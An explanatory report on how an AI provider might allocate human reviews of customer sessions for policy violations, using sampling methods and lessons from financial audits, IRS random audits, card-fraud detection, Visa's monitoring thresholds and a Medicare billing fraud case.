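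The standard tailored method is Neyman allocation, covered in textbooks such as William Cochran's *Sampling Techniques*. It is designed to give the most precise estimate of a total, here the number of violations across all customers. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to N × S, where N is its number of sessions and S is the standard deviation of the results within it.

The standard deviation measures how much individual results differ. If a share p of sessions are violations and the rest are clean, it equals √(p(1 − p)). When nearly every session is clean, another review will probably find a clean session too, so it adds little information.

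For a fixed total number of reviews, the estimated total is most precise when the number of reviews in each stratum, n, is proportional to NS, where N is the number of items in the stratum and S is the standard deviation of the values being estimated. Each stratum adds about N²S²/n to the variance of the estimated total, so one more review there reduces the variance by about N²S²/n². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review to it from the other improves the estimate. No such move helps once NS/n is the same in every stratum.

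For the invented provider, the calculation goes like this:

| Stratum | Sessions (N) | Violation rate | Standard deviation (S) | N × S | Share of reviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 50 million | 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.50 million | 18% | 1,812 |
| Middling | 40 million | 0.1% | 0.0316 | 1.26 million | 46% | 4,582 |
| Small | 10 million | 1% | 0.0995 | 0.99 million | 36% | 3,606 |

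The largest customers send half of the traffic but get less than a fifth of the reviews, while the small customers' share of reviews is more than three times their share of traffic. With this division, the standard error of the estimated total is about 27,600 violations, compared with about 37,900 when reviews are divided in proportion to traffic. With proportional division, the provider would need roughly 18,900 reviews to reach the lower standard error.

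Neyman allocation depends on violation rates that the provider may not know. If the giants' rate were 0.1%, the same as the middling customers', the giants' correct share of the reviews would be 41%. European auditors start with figures from earlier audits or a small pilot sample, and the provider could do the same and update them as results came in. At a rate of 0.1%, the provider would find about two violations a week in 1,812 reviews, so it would probably notice within a few weeks that its estimate was too low.

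The provider can also have a good estimate of the total and still know very little about each giant. Each giant gets about 360 reviews under this division, and if all of them are clean, the upper bound on that giant's violations is still about 83,000. A provider that cares about individual giants needs a minimum number of reviews for each. The EU regulation also sets a low minimum of three items from each randomly sampled stratum.

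The formula can also account for harm and review time. If the provider wants to estimate total harm, and a violation at a giant does ten times as much damage as one elsewhere, it multiplies the giants' standard deviation by ten. If the giants' sessions take longer to review, it divides each group's N × S by the square root of the review time per session. A long agent run could easily take four times as long to read as a short conversation, which would halve the giants' N × S relative to other customers'.

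| Method | Giants | Middling | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Neyman allocation | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Neyman, with violations at giants ten times as harmful | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Neyman, with giants' sessions four times as costly to review | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Both changes together would give the giants a little over half of the reviews. The harm estimate therefore matters far more than the choice between Neyman and traffic-proportional sampling, and it is the figure the provider is least likely to know.

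### Correcting for unequal chances

When some sessions are more likely to be selected than others, the raw results are misleading. Under Neyman allocation, the provider would find about 41 violations in its 10,000 reviews, or 0.41%, compared with a true rate of 0.145%. The sample rate is too high because reviewers read a disproportionate number of sessions from small customers, which break the rules more often.

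Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each violation found by the probability of selecting its session. A small customer's session had about one chance in 2,770 of being selected, so one violation there counts as 2,770. A violation from a middling customer counts as about 8,730, and one from a giant as about 27,600. If reviewers find 36 violations among the small customers, five among the middling ones and none among the giants, the weighted estimate is about 143,000, close to the true 145,000.

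The method works because each violation adds exactly one to the estimate on average. A violation with probability q of selection adds 1/q when it is selected and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is q × 1/q = 1. This holds for any probabilities above zero. The auditor with the twelve-entry ledger used the same method. Entry H had a 30,000/130,000 chance of selection, and dividing its $3,000 error by that chance gives the $13,000 projection.

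An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular week. In about five weeks out of six, the provider would find no violations among the giants and estimate zero. In the other weeks, it would usually find one and estimate 27,600. The true number would be 5,000 every week. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California (2009)* describes a similar difficulty in financial and election audits, where most errors are zero or small but a few can be large. Margins of error that assume a bell-shaped distribution can then be very inaccurate.

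Weighting also lets a provider use its classifiers to choose which sessions to review, even if the classifiers may be inaccurate. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for an auditor whose AI system predicts how badly each entry is misstated. The auditor selects entries with probability proportional to recorded value multiplied by the AI's score, examines them by hand, and weights each result by the inverse of its probability. The auditor needs to examine fewer entries if the AI is accurate, and the stated confidence level holds even if it isn't, though the estimate is then less precise.

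Their method also lets the auditor check the result after every examination and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't permit this, because someone who keeps checking has many chances to stop on a misleading result. A provider that reviews sessions continuously would need the same protection. Shekhar and colleagues compare their approach with examining entries from the largest down until the remainder is too small to matter. That gives complete certainty, but with random sampling the auditor can stop much earlier by accepting a small risk, such as 1%, of being wrong.

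The correction fails when a provider reviews only flagged sessions, because unflagged sessions then have no chance of being selected. Under GAO's manual, auditors may not project the results of a hand-picked selection onto the entries they left out. The IRS has the same problem with audits it chooses on suspicion, and uses random audits to correct for it.

Even a fairly large random sample of unflagged sessions gives only a rough check. Suppose the provider uses 8,000 reviews on alerts and 2,000 on the roughly 99.8 million sessions that its classifiers passed. If all 2,000 are clean, the upper bound on the missed rate is 0.15%, which still allows for about 150,000 missed violations, more than the 145,000 the classifiers were assumed to catch. But the sample would quickly expose a classifier that was missing one violation in every few hundred sessions.

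### Where sessions differ from ledger entries

Monetary-unit sampling works well because the ledger gives the value of each entry before the auditor looks at it. Auditors also generally use the method when that value limits the possible error, so that an entry recorded at $1,000 can't be wrong by more than $1,000. A provider knows how many tokens a session used and what the customer paid, but neither limits the harm, since an agent can delete a company's database in a short session that costs a few cents.

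GAO's manual does not allow monetary-unit sampling when the individual amounts are unknown. One alternative it gives is a plain random sample, with a preliminary size at least 25% larger than for monetary-unit sampling. The manual calls the 25% a rough estimate. The figure also assumes that the auditor knows the total value at stake, so it probably understates the increase a provider would need.

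An agent's access is a better guide to possible harm than its traffic is, so the provider could review every session with the most dangerous permissions, as auditors check every large entry. If it could identify 3,000 such sessions a week, it could read them all and spread the other 7,000 reviews across the remaining traffic. But a bank or a hospital group may have far too many of these sessions to review in full, and the provider doesn't always know what the customer has connected to the model.

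Auditors can also miss amounts that are recorded too low. A $1 million debt recorded as $10,000 has only a small chance of selection, and a debt missing from the ledger has none. To find missing debts, auditors sample from another source, such as payments made after the end of the year, and check whether each item appears in the accounts. A provider could similarly start from complaints, fraud reports or security incidents and check whether its screening had flagged the sessions involved.

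Sessions from customers with zero data retention agreements leave no record to review. Under GAO's manual, an auditor who can't examine a selected entry or find a suitable alternative test counts it as a misstatement. Applied literally, that rule would count every selected session from these customers as a violation. The EU regulation lets auditors exclude or replace items that lack documents and adjust the result to cover them, but this assumes that the missing items resemble the others. A provider has little basis for that assumption, especially if people with something to hide prefer not to have their sessions stored.

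Unlike ledger entries, some customers also change their behaviour when they learn how the provider selects sessions. If the provider closely reviews every account above a certain size, an abuser can split the work between smaller accounts. Neyman allocation creates the opposite incentive, because the provider reviews giants' sessions at a tenth of the rate for small accounts. An abuser who sends 10,000 sessions through small accounts would face about 3.6 reviews on average, compared with about 0.36 for the same sessions sent through a giant's stolen credentials.

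Neither move helps an abuser if the provider samples in proportion to traffic, because every session then has the same one-in-10,000 chance of review. A provider could reserve part of its budget for this kind of sampling and allocate the rest according to expected harm and violation rate. If it reserved half, every session would have at least a one-in-20,000 chance of review, whichever account an abuser used.

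## How the US tax authority divides audits between suspicion and chance

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, chooses most of the returns it audits because something in them suggests unpaid tax. Since the 2001 tax year, it has also audited a much smaller random set under its National Research Program to learn how much tax goes unpaid among people it has no reason to suspect.

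The IRS can audit only a small share of the returns it receives. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* gives an audit rate of 0.3% for the 161 million individual returns for 2021, the latest year for which the normal time limit on audits has passed. In the fiscal year to September 2025, the agency closed 497,621 audits of all kinds, four-fifths of them by mail, and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax. The random sample has recently been about 4,000 returns a year, equal to less than 1% of the audits closed that year.

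### What each kind of audit is for

The US tax authority often uses a score to choose ordinary audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the score for individuals, the Discriminant Function, which combines figures from a return to predict whether an audit would change the tax bill significantly. A higher score makes an audit more likely, and the auditor then concentrates on particular issues.

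For a research audit, the IRS sorts returns into groups by characteristics such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then picks some at random from each group. Its auditors check the selected returns almost line by line. The IRS then weights the results to represent the whole country, as financial auditors do with unequal samples from a ledger.

The IRS uses the research audits mainly to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, and as examples to train the score. It uses ordinary audits of individuals for neither purpose. *Tax Gap* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the IRS estimated the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

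Without random audits, the agency could not correct the score's blind spots. Suppose a new kind of false deduction spreads among people whose returns otherwise look ordinary. The score ranks them low, so nobody audits them, and the next version of the score is built without examples of the scheme. The agency's success rate still looks good, because it counts only the returns that the score picked out. A random sample would include the scheme about as often as it occurs. An AI provider that reviews only alerts has the same problem as an agency that audits only high-scoring returns.

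Random selection doesn't help when the auditor misses a problem in the return. The IRS adjusts for this with a statistical technique that accounts for differences in examiners' skill and experience. The adjustment raises its estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, so nearly half of the estimate is tax that no auditor found. GAO criticised the agency for not investigating why auditors missed it. In one pilot, two groups of IRS examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues. A provider could likewise give the same random sessions to two reviewers and measure how often they disagree.

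### Replaying nine years of audits

Henderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one selection system could both raise revenue and estimate the tax gap. They used the research audits for 2006 to 2014, which covered about 12,800 to 15,600 returns a year. Auditors had already examined all of these returns, so the researchers could simulate those years with different selection methods and see what each would have found.

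Every year, each method received about 500 figures from each of roughly 11,000 returns and chose 600 returns to "audit". Audit results arrived late, as they do in practice, so the choices for 2008 relied on results from 2006. All methods chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran the exercise 20 times, each time with a different random sample of four-fifths of the returns.

The simplest targeted method, called greedy, predicted the extra tax from each return and selected the 600 returns with the highest predictions. A second method filled 10%, 20% or 40% of the places with randomly chosen returns. A third added a bonus to especially uncertain predictions, in order to explore returns whose extra tax was hard to predict.

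The researchers' method, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns with similar predictions and then chose among the groups by lottery, giving better odds to groups with higher predictions. In the versions they highlight, the method automatically selected the 480 returns with the highest predictions and filled the other 120 places by lottery. Every remaining return had some chance of selection, so the researchers could correct the estimate with inverse-probability weighting.

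| Selection method | Basis of the tax-gap estimate | Extra tax found | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model's predictions | $43.6 million | 21.5% |
| 10% random | Model's predictions | $41.3 million | 10.5% |
| 10% random | Random part only | $41.3 million | 40.8% |
| 20% random | Random part only | $38.7 million | 32.2% |
| 40% random | Random part only | $33.1 million | 22.0% |
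| Adaptive bin sampling (lower-error version) | Weighted results | $40.5 million | 26.8% |
| Entirely random | Random sample | $12.7 million | 13.1% |

Targeted audits found more than three times as much tax as random ones. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in these experiments. The loss rose to 11% when a fifth were chosen at random and 24% when two-fifths were. The first random audits reduce revenue the least because they replace audits of the least promising targeted returns.

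Greedy selection found the most tax, but its estimate of the total was off by 16.4% on average. With a 10% random share, this bias fell to 6.1%. Adaptive bin sampling reduced it to 0.6%, though the estimate varied widely between runs. Choosing 120 audits by its lottery still found more revenue, with a smaller typical error, than choosing them by a plain random draw.

In a typical year, the model trained with a 10% random share gave the most accurate estimate, better even than the one from an entirely random sample. Unlike the other estimates, it drew on what the model had learned in earlier years. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nobody can guarantee that the bias will stay small, and federal guidance has called for unbiased estimates. A provider has more freedom and might reasonably accept a few per cent of bias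 for a steadier figure. But the researchers could measure the bias only because they had the audit result for every return. A provider without such complete results would have to keep checking the model against new random reviews.

The method that favoured uncertain predictions audited more high-income people than the greedy method without finding more tax, because prediction errors were larger at high incomes. A provider that sent reviewers where its model's predictions were least certain could likewise end up reading its largest customers' sessions for little benefit. When the model was trained only on the random picks, the audits found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than when it was trained on all the picks. The IRS trains its score for individuals on research audits alone, so it may be missing useful information from its ordinary audits.

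The experiment probably understates the value of random selection. Greedy selection made many accidental discoveries because its predictions were so poor that it picked returns much like those in a random draw. The researchers warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. They also assumed that taxpayers don't react to the selection method. To keep the predictions stable, they capped the top 1% of audit results at the 99th percentile, which is a problem for a heavy-tailed population because it removed much of the influence of the few returns with enormous errors. Those returns are the closest equivalent to a disaster at one giant customer.

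### What the IRS has done since

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its audit selection but would not directly use any of the paper's models. According to GAO, the IRS chose 4,000 research audits for the 2019 tax year in the traditional way and another 4,000 with AI models, then dropped the traditional method.

The new design selects some returns at random and others because they look suspicious. The models first group returns by how much each might reveal about new or rare kinds of error. The IRS then draws 1,500 at random from these groups, giving every return some chance of selection, and picks another 2,500 based on how likely they are to lead to a large change in tax. So even within the research programme, most audits now go to returns that already look suspicious.

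The sample also shrank, from 45,000 returns in 2001 to about 14,200 in 2015 and 4,000 in 2021. IRS officials told GAO that the reduction would make the tax-gap estimate less certain despite the better targeting, especially for individual types of income or credit. The number of sampled taxpayers claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. GAO also found that the IRS had committed to the new method before evaluating it and had set no targets for judging it.

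Staff cuts have since reduced audits of both kinds. The division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, according to Taxgirl (2026). Its examiners also carry out the research audits, so the pause may well have delayed those too. The Washington Times (2026) reports GAO's warning that fewer audits leave the IRS with less data to train its AI models.

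According to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026), IRS head Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that year that technology was helping the agency target audits more efficiently. Audits of partnerships had fallen 76% in two years. A higher yield per audit would not prove him right, because an agency can raise its average by dropping its least productive audits. The IRS would need random audits to find out how much tax it was now missing.

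### The largest corporations

For many years the IRS routinely examined its largest corporate taxpayers, much as a financial auditor examines the largest entries in a ledger. Its Coordinated Industry Case programme covered more than 100 companies, which it generally audited continuously. These companies accounted for 82% of the adjustments proposed by the large-business division's audit teams, according to a note on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

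The Large Corporate Compliance programme replaced it, starting with 2017 returns. Local staff had previously identified the companies by hand. Under the new programme, according to the IRS manual, an automated points system identifies the large corporations, and data analysis then sorts them into categories to help choose which to audit.

Audit rates for the largest companies have halved, but those for medium-sized companies have fallen much further:

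| Company assets | Audit rate, 2015 returns | Audit rate, 2021 returns |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $50 million | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| $250 million to $500 million | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 29.8% | 5.7% |
| $5 billion to $20 billion | 43.9% | 18.5% |
| $20 billion or more | 71.6% | 35.9% |

The new programme can't explain the whole pattern, because rates were already falling before 2017 and the agency was losing examiners. But a provider whose review budget shrinks could see the same pattern. Managers have obvious reasons to protect reviews of the largest customers, and automated checks can handle small accounts cheaply, so the cuts would fall on reviews of mid-sized customers.

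The case for concentrating on the largest companies is that each audit leads to far more recommended tax. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) reports 281 audits of companies with at least $20 billion in assets in fiscal 2025. They led to $8.6 billion in recommended tax, or about $31 million each. The other 7,214 corporate audits averaged less than $500,000.

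The IRS may never collect much of this money. The largest companies disputed $7.4 billion of recommended tax that year. Corporate audits can also show that a company has paid too much, and the IRS reported $7.8 billion in refunds to corporations after examinations in the same year.

Large audits also take far longer. In fiscal 2018, the large-business division spent an average of 390 hours on each large-business return and 23 on each individual return, according to *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). The report also found that, over four years, the division spent 10.4 million hours on corporations with at least $10 million in assets and recommended $51.7 billion in additional tax, which works out to about $5,000 an hour. That average combines $10 million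 companies with the very largest, so it doesn't show where one more hour would bring in the most. A provider should track reviewers' hours for each stratum, since violations per review would overstate the return on reviewers' time for groups whose sessions take longest to read.

The inspectors also found that the division's score was a poor guide, since 55% of the returns it selected directly by score over those four years ended with no change in tax. TIGTA criticised the division for not adequately checking whether higher scores led to larger corrections. The National Research Program samples individuals' returns, so it provides no baseline for large corporations. Without one, nobody can tell whether the 55% reflects a flawed score or simply how many large companies file correct returns.

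### A random share of the provider's reviews

Suppose the invented provider uses all 10,000 weekly reviews on alerts picked at random. About 59% of alerts are real, so reviewers find roughly 5,920 violations, but they learn nothing about what the classifiers miss. If the provider instead reserves 2,000 reviews for random sessions and divides them between the strata by Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of a total, the giants get about 360, the middling customers 920 and the small ones 720. The other 8,000 reviews find about 4,740 violations and the random ones about eight, so reviewers find nearly 1,200 fewer violations a week, a drop of about a fifth. But the provider gets an estimate of all violations that doesn't depend on the classifiers, with a standard error of 43% after one week and about 12% after 13 weeks if the rates hold steady. Random reviews can also reveal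 what the classifiers miss. If they were missing a new kind of abuse in 1% of small customers' sessions, reviewers would find about seven cases in the first week. If they were missing a problem in 0.1% of the giants' sessions, reviewers would take about three weeks, on average, to find the first case.

| Random reviews per week | Violations found per week | Standard error after one week |
|---|---|---|
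| None | 5,920 | No independent estimate |
| 1,000 | 5,330 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 4,750 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 3,570 | 30% |

When the provider reserves part of its review budget for random checks, the number of violations it catches from alerts falls in proportion to the reserve, whereas the simulated IRS lost only a twentieth of its revenue when it gave the first tenth of its audits to random selection. The provider loses more because it chooses which alerts to review at random. If it could rank alerts by how likely they were to be real, it would drop the least likely ones first and miss fewer violations.

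### The burden on innocent customers

Critics object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the experiments by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of randomly chosen returns needed a correction of less than $200, compared with 37% of those chosen by the greedy method. The objection is stronger for an AI provider because violations are much rarer. All but about eight of the 2,000 random reviews would expose the work of someone who had broken no rule. Reviewers would read nearly 1,200 more sessions with no violation each week than if they spent those reviews on alerts, which turn up violations more often.

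Random review would burden each small customer only slightly. With 720 reviews a week spread over a million small customers, each could expect one about every 27 years. Targeted review also intrudes on innocent people, and tends to choose the same ones repeatedly. A security researcher whose legitimate work resembles hacking might set off alerts every week. Random reviews would help the provider discover when a group attracts far more alerts than its real violations justify.

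Henderson and colleagues add that broad deterrence requires some unpredictability, since people who know they will never be audited may stop complying. They acknowledge that the evidence on how well audits deter evasion is mixed. The chance of a review probably deters some people who misuse AI deliberately, but it won't deter an agent that misunderstands its instructions.

Some of the concern about privacy remains. A research audit takes a taxpayer's time and requires paperwork, while a session review requires no effort from the customer but may let a stranger read a medical question or a company's unreleased code. The provider could have a model read the random sessions first and pass only the doubtful ones to people, with names removed. That would spare most customers a human reader. But if the model missed the same problems as the classifiers, it would clear the sessions that the random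 sample was meant to catch, so people would still have to read some of the cleared sessions.

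## How payment fraud is found when a few merchants or billers dominate volume

A card company has milliseconds to accept or refuse a payment, and its investigators can later check only a few of the payments that went through. AI providers are in much the same position.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system, based on one that their industrial partner used every day. While the customer waits, the company checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and uses fixed rules to block obviously fraudulent payments. These rules have to be very precise, because each false alarm blocks a genuine payment. Once a payment has gone through, the system compares it with the cardholder's past spending, and a trained model estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators then phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments. When they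 confirm a fraud, the company blocks the card, and the investigators usually check its other recent payments.

The investigators' time limits the number of alerts, which the researchers call k. In their simplified version, the system sorts each day's payments by probability of fraud and sends the top k to the investigators. They judge a model by its precision among those alerts:

P(k) = frauds among the top k alerts ÷ k

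How well the model ranks payments further down the list doesn't matter, because nobody will look at them. The researchers also measure precision by card, because one phone call can settle every recent payment on a card. If investigators check 100 cards and 40 turn out to be compromised, card precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were compromised that day, the highest possible precision was 50%, so the team achieved 80% of the maximum.

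The researchers tested several models on 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders, made between 2013 and 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. In the larger of their two datasets, that works out at about 185,000 payments a day, roughly 440 of them fraudulent, and they assumed that investigators could check 100 cards. These are the results for that dataset:

| What the model learned from | Precision among top alerts | Card precision | AUC |
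|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' findings and later labels, in separate models with averaged scores | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' findings only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week (impossible in practice) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' findings and later labels, in one model | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Later labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

The best model's top alerts were about 320 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random payment. The model trained on complete labels had the highest AUC, a common accuracy measure that gives the probability of ranking a random fraud above a random genuine payment. But it gave investigators worse alerts than the model trained only on their own findings. The researchers attribute this to the investigators' findings coming from risky payments, like those the model has to rank at the top of the list. An AI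 provider that chooses the classifier with the highest AUC could likewise give its reviewers a worse list.

The payments in this study are more than a decade old, but fraud teams still work in much the same way. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes banks that score payments with rules or predictive models and send those above a threshold to an analyst. It proposes that language models do part of the investigation, which could greatly increase the number of alerts a team can check. In the earlier dataset, raising the limit from 100 cards a day to 300 increased the best model's result from 40% to 48% of the maximum possible.

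### Late and selective labels

Investigators' findings are available the same day. Cardholders report other frauds when they read their statements, which can take weeks. The company treats a payment as genuine if nobody has disputed it after a set period, such as a month. By then, fraudsters may have changed their methods, so a model that relies on these later labels is always somewhat out of date.

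Investigators' findings are more recent, but they mostly cover payments that an earlier model had already flagged as suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried the standard correction, which gives less weight to the kinds of payment most likely to be selected for investigation. It reduced the precision of the model trained on investigators' findings from 73% to 68% in the later dataset and from 73% to 59% in the earlier one. The payments most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave less weight to the examples most useful for training.

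Random checks, like the tax authority's, would provide labels for a less selective set of payments. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because those checks would take time from riskier cases. A provider that wants random reviews may therefore have to assign them to separate staff, or judge its reviewers by something other than the number of violations they find.

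An AI provider also has no equivalent of the cardholder who reads a statement and disputes a charge. Some victims will report a scam or a break-in, but they often won't know that an AI model was involved. A lack of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence that a session was harmless than that a card payment was legitimate.

### One classifier and three sizes of customer

All the models' alerts became more precise in February 2015, when the data contained the most compromised cards, and less precise in October 2014, when it contained the fewest. Precision depends on how common fraud is as well as how good the model is, which is why the invented provider's alerts were much less precise for giants than for small customers.

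If the classifier catches only 90% of violations instead of all, and still wrongly flags 0.1% of clean sessions, an alert multiplies the odds that a session is a violation by 900 (90% divided by 0.1%). This raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:11 for a giant customer, a precision of 8%, and from 1:99 to about 9:1 for a small customer, a precision of 90%.

| Stratum | Violations flagged | Clean sessions flagged | Total alerts | Precision |
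|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 4,500 | 49,995 | 54,495 | 8% |
| Middling | 36,000 | 39,960 | 75,960 | 47% |
| Small | 90,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 | 90% |
| All | 130,500 | 99,855 | 230,355 | 57% |

The provider has about 230,000 alerts a week and can review 10,000. It could choose them in several ways. The next table treats all alerts within a stratum as equally likely to be real:

| How the provider chooses alerts | Giant | Middling | Small | Violations found |
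|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,370 | 3,300 | 4,340 | 5,670 |
| A third from each stratum | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 4,860 |
| Most precise stratum first | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 9,010 |

With random selection, reviewers spend nearly a quarter of their time on the giants and find about 195 violations there, or 3% of the total. This is because the provider applies the same threshold to everyone, even though the evidence for a giant's session must be about 100 times as strong as for a small customer's to make a violation equally likely.

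Reviewing the most precise alerts first finds the most violations, but small customers' alerts alone would take ten times the budget to review. Reviewers would then see a very large customer's session only if its score was exceptionally high. To account for harm, the provider can multiply each alert's probability of being a violation by the likely damage. Card companies can similarly weight alerts by payment amount, though Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that this can produce many false alarms.

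The provider could also set a higher threshold for giants. Suppose this cut the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the share of violations it catches from 90% to 60%. The giants' alerts would fall from about 54,500 to 5,500, and 55% of them would be real violations. If reviewers chose at random from all alerts, they would find about 7,110 violations instead of 5,670. They would read only 300 of the giants' sessions but find about 165 violations in them, nearly as many as before.

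The drawback is that 2,000 of the large accounts' violations would raise no alert, compared with 500 under the single threshold. Abusers would also have a reason to get into a large account, because 40% of violations there would go unflagged, compared with 10% elsewhere.

Small customers could also fairly complain, since a harmless session would be 20 times as likely to raise an alert if it came from a small customer, only because other small customers break the rules more often. But the single threshold is unequal too. Reviewers read 11 innocent sessions for every violation they find at a giant, and one innocent session for every nine violations at small customers. When violation rates differ this much, the same classifier can't give every innocent session an equal chance of an alert and also make every alert equally likely to be correct.

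The provider can avoid much of the unfairness by using separate thresholds only to decide which sessions people read. It would keep a single threshold for blocking a response or stopping an agent, so the same session would have the same immediate consequences for any customer.

Whichever rule it uses, the provider would do better to leave alerts out of the next classifier's training data until someone has reviewed them. If it reviewed alerts at random and, like a card company, treated everything unconfirmed as clean, about 96% of the week's violations would enter the training data with the wrong label. Most of these would come from the 220,000 alerts that nobody had time to read.

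### Visa's ratio and minimum count

Card networks also have to decide when a merchant as a whole has too much fraud, and their rules have to work for both a corner shop and a global retailer. Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which Visa (2025) introduced in its current form in June 2025, the network calculates a monthly ratio for payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases:

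VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

Visa applies the ratio first to acquirers, the banks and payment companies that handle card payments for merchants. If the acquirer is within its limits, Visa checks the individual merchants. In the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, the thresholds are:

| Who Visa checks | Ratio | Minimum monthly fraud reports and disputes |
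|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% | 1,500 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% | 1,500 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% | 1,500 |

The merchant threshold fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on April 1, 2026, according to *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com.

Visa flags a merchant only if it meets both a minimum ratio of cases to payments and a minimum count of 1,500 cases. If Visa used only the ratio, it would flag a shop that had one dispute among its 50 payments that month, which is 2%. Using only the count would flag almost every very large merchant, since one with 10 million payments reaches 1,500 cases at a rate of only 0.015%.

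This can still miss both small and large merchants. The two merchant limits meet at 100,000 payments a month, where 1,500 cases are 1.5%. A merchant with 10,000 payments could have 1,400 cases, or 14%, without reaching the minimum count, and one with 10 million payments could have 140,000 cases, or 1.4%, and stay below the ratio.

The acquirer test partly closes the gap for large merchants. If an acquirer handled payments only for the merchant with 140,000 cases, the acquirer's ratio would be twice the "excessive" level. But if it also handled 100 million other payments with a ratio of 0.2%, its overall ratio would be about 0.31%, and Visa would flag neither the acquirer nor the merchant.

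Visa's merchant thresholds would leave far too large a gap for the invented provider. If it applied them to weekly sessions, a giant could have almost 150,000 violations before anyone acted, more than all of the provider's customers have together. A middling customer would have to reach 1,500 violations, or 3.75% of its sessions, and a small customer with ten sessions could never qualify. The provider would also need an absolute limit for giants, perhaps 5,000 violations a week (a rate of 0.05%), and would need to count small customers' violations across linked accounts.

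Enforcing that limit would be harder for the provider than for Visa. Cardholders and their banks report fraud whether or not Visa has examined the merchant. The provider mostly finds violations by looking for them, so a customer could appear to have more violations only because reviewers had read more of its sessions. Reviewing sessions at random avoids this bias, but if a large customer's violation rate were right at the 0.05% limit, 1,000 random reviews would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one violation.

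Visa has a separate test for enumeration, in which criminals try large numbers of card details to see which ones work. It applies when a merchant has at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of its payment requests. Many of these attempts fail and never become settled payments, which is a good reason to count them separately. An AI provider could also keep a separate count of repeated attempts to get past a model's refusals.

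### Catheter billing in Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, offers a test of another signal, sudden growth. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) reports that the programme pays more than a billion claims a year to over 1.4 million health care providers. Staff generally check the medical records behind fewer than 1% of claims, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, looks mainly for unusual patterns in each provider's billing.

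In June 2025, the Justice Department charged 19 people in what it called its largest health care fraud case by amount of loss. CMS's announcement, *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), alleges that a foreign criminal organisation bought dozens of American medical supply companies, then used the stolen identities of more than a million people to bill for urinary catheters and other equipment.

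| Official figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claims submitted to Medicare | $10.6 billion |
| Amount Medicare was due to pay | About $4.45 billion |
| Amount Medicare actually paid | About $41 million |
| Amount supplemental insurers paid | About $900 million |

A few suppliers accounted for most of the money in the catheter billing case. CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study* attributes the suspicious billing to 15 suppliers that had recently changed owners, and reports that the agency stopped $4.2 billion in payments to them. The American Hospital Association's *Letter to CMS Administrator Brooks-LaSure* cites an analysis which found that spending on two types of catheter rose from $153 million in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2023, with ten suppliers accounting for almost all of the increase.

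The $900 million is uncertain. Supplemental insurers cover patients' share of Medicare bills. Representatives of private insurers told GAO that the insurers might have lost tens of millions of dollars to the 15 suppliers, but gave no exact amounts. The Justice Department's figure covers a larger group of suppliers and more types of equipment. The insurers had kept paying partly because Medicare's system showed the claims as approved while CMS was withholding its own payments. CMS began sending them lists of suspended suppliers in December 2025.

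### How long detection took

CMS says the increase began in early 2023 and that it discovered the increase in the same period, so by its account detection took a few months at most. It quickly stopped most of the payments and expelled the 15 suppliers between late 2023 and 2024. The criminal charges came more than two years after the discovery.

Members of an association of medical groups and hospitals traced a surge in catheter bills over the previous two years to seven companies, according to Press Herald. In the analysis the association cited, spending had been rising since 2021, so some of the suspicious billing may have begun before CMS noticed it.

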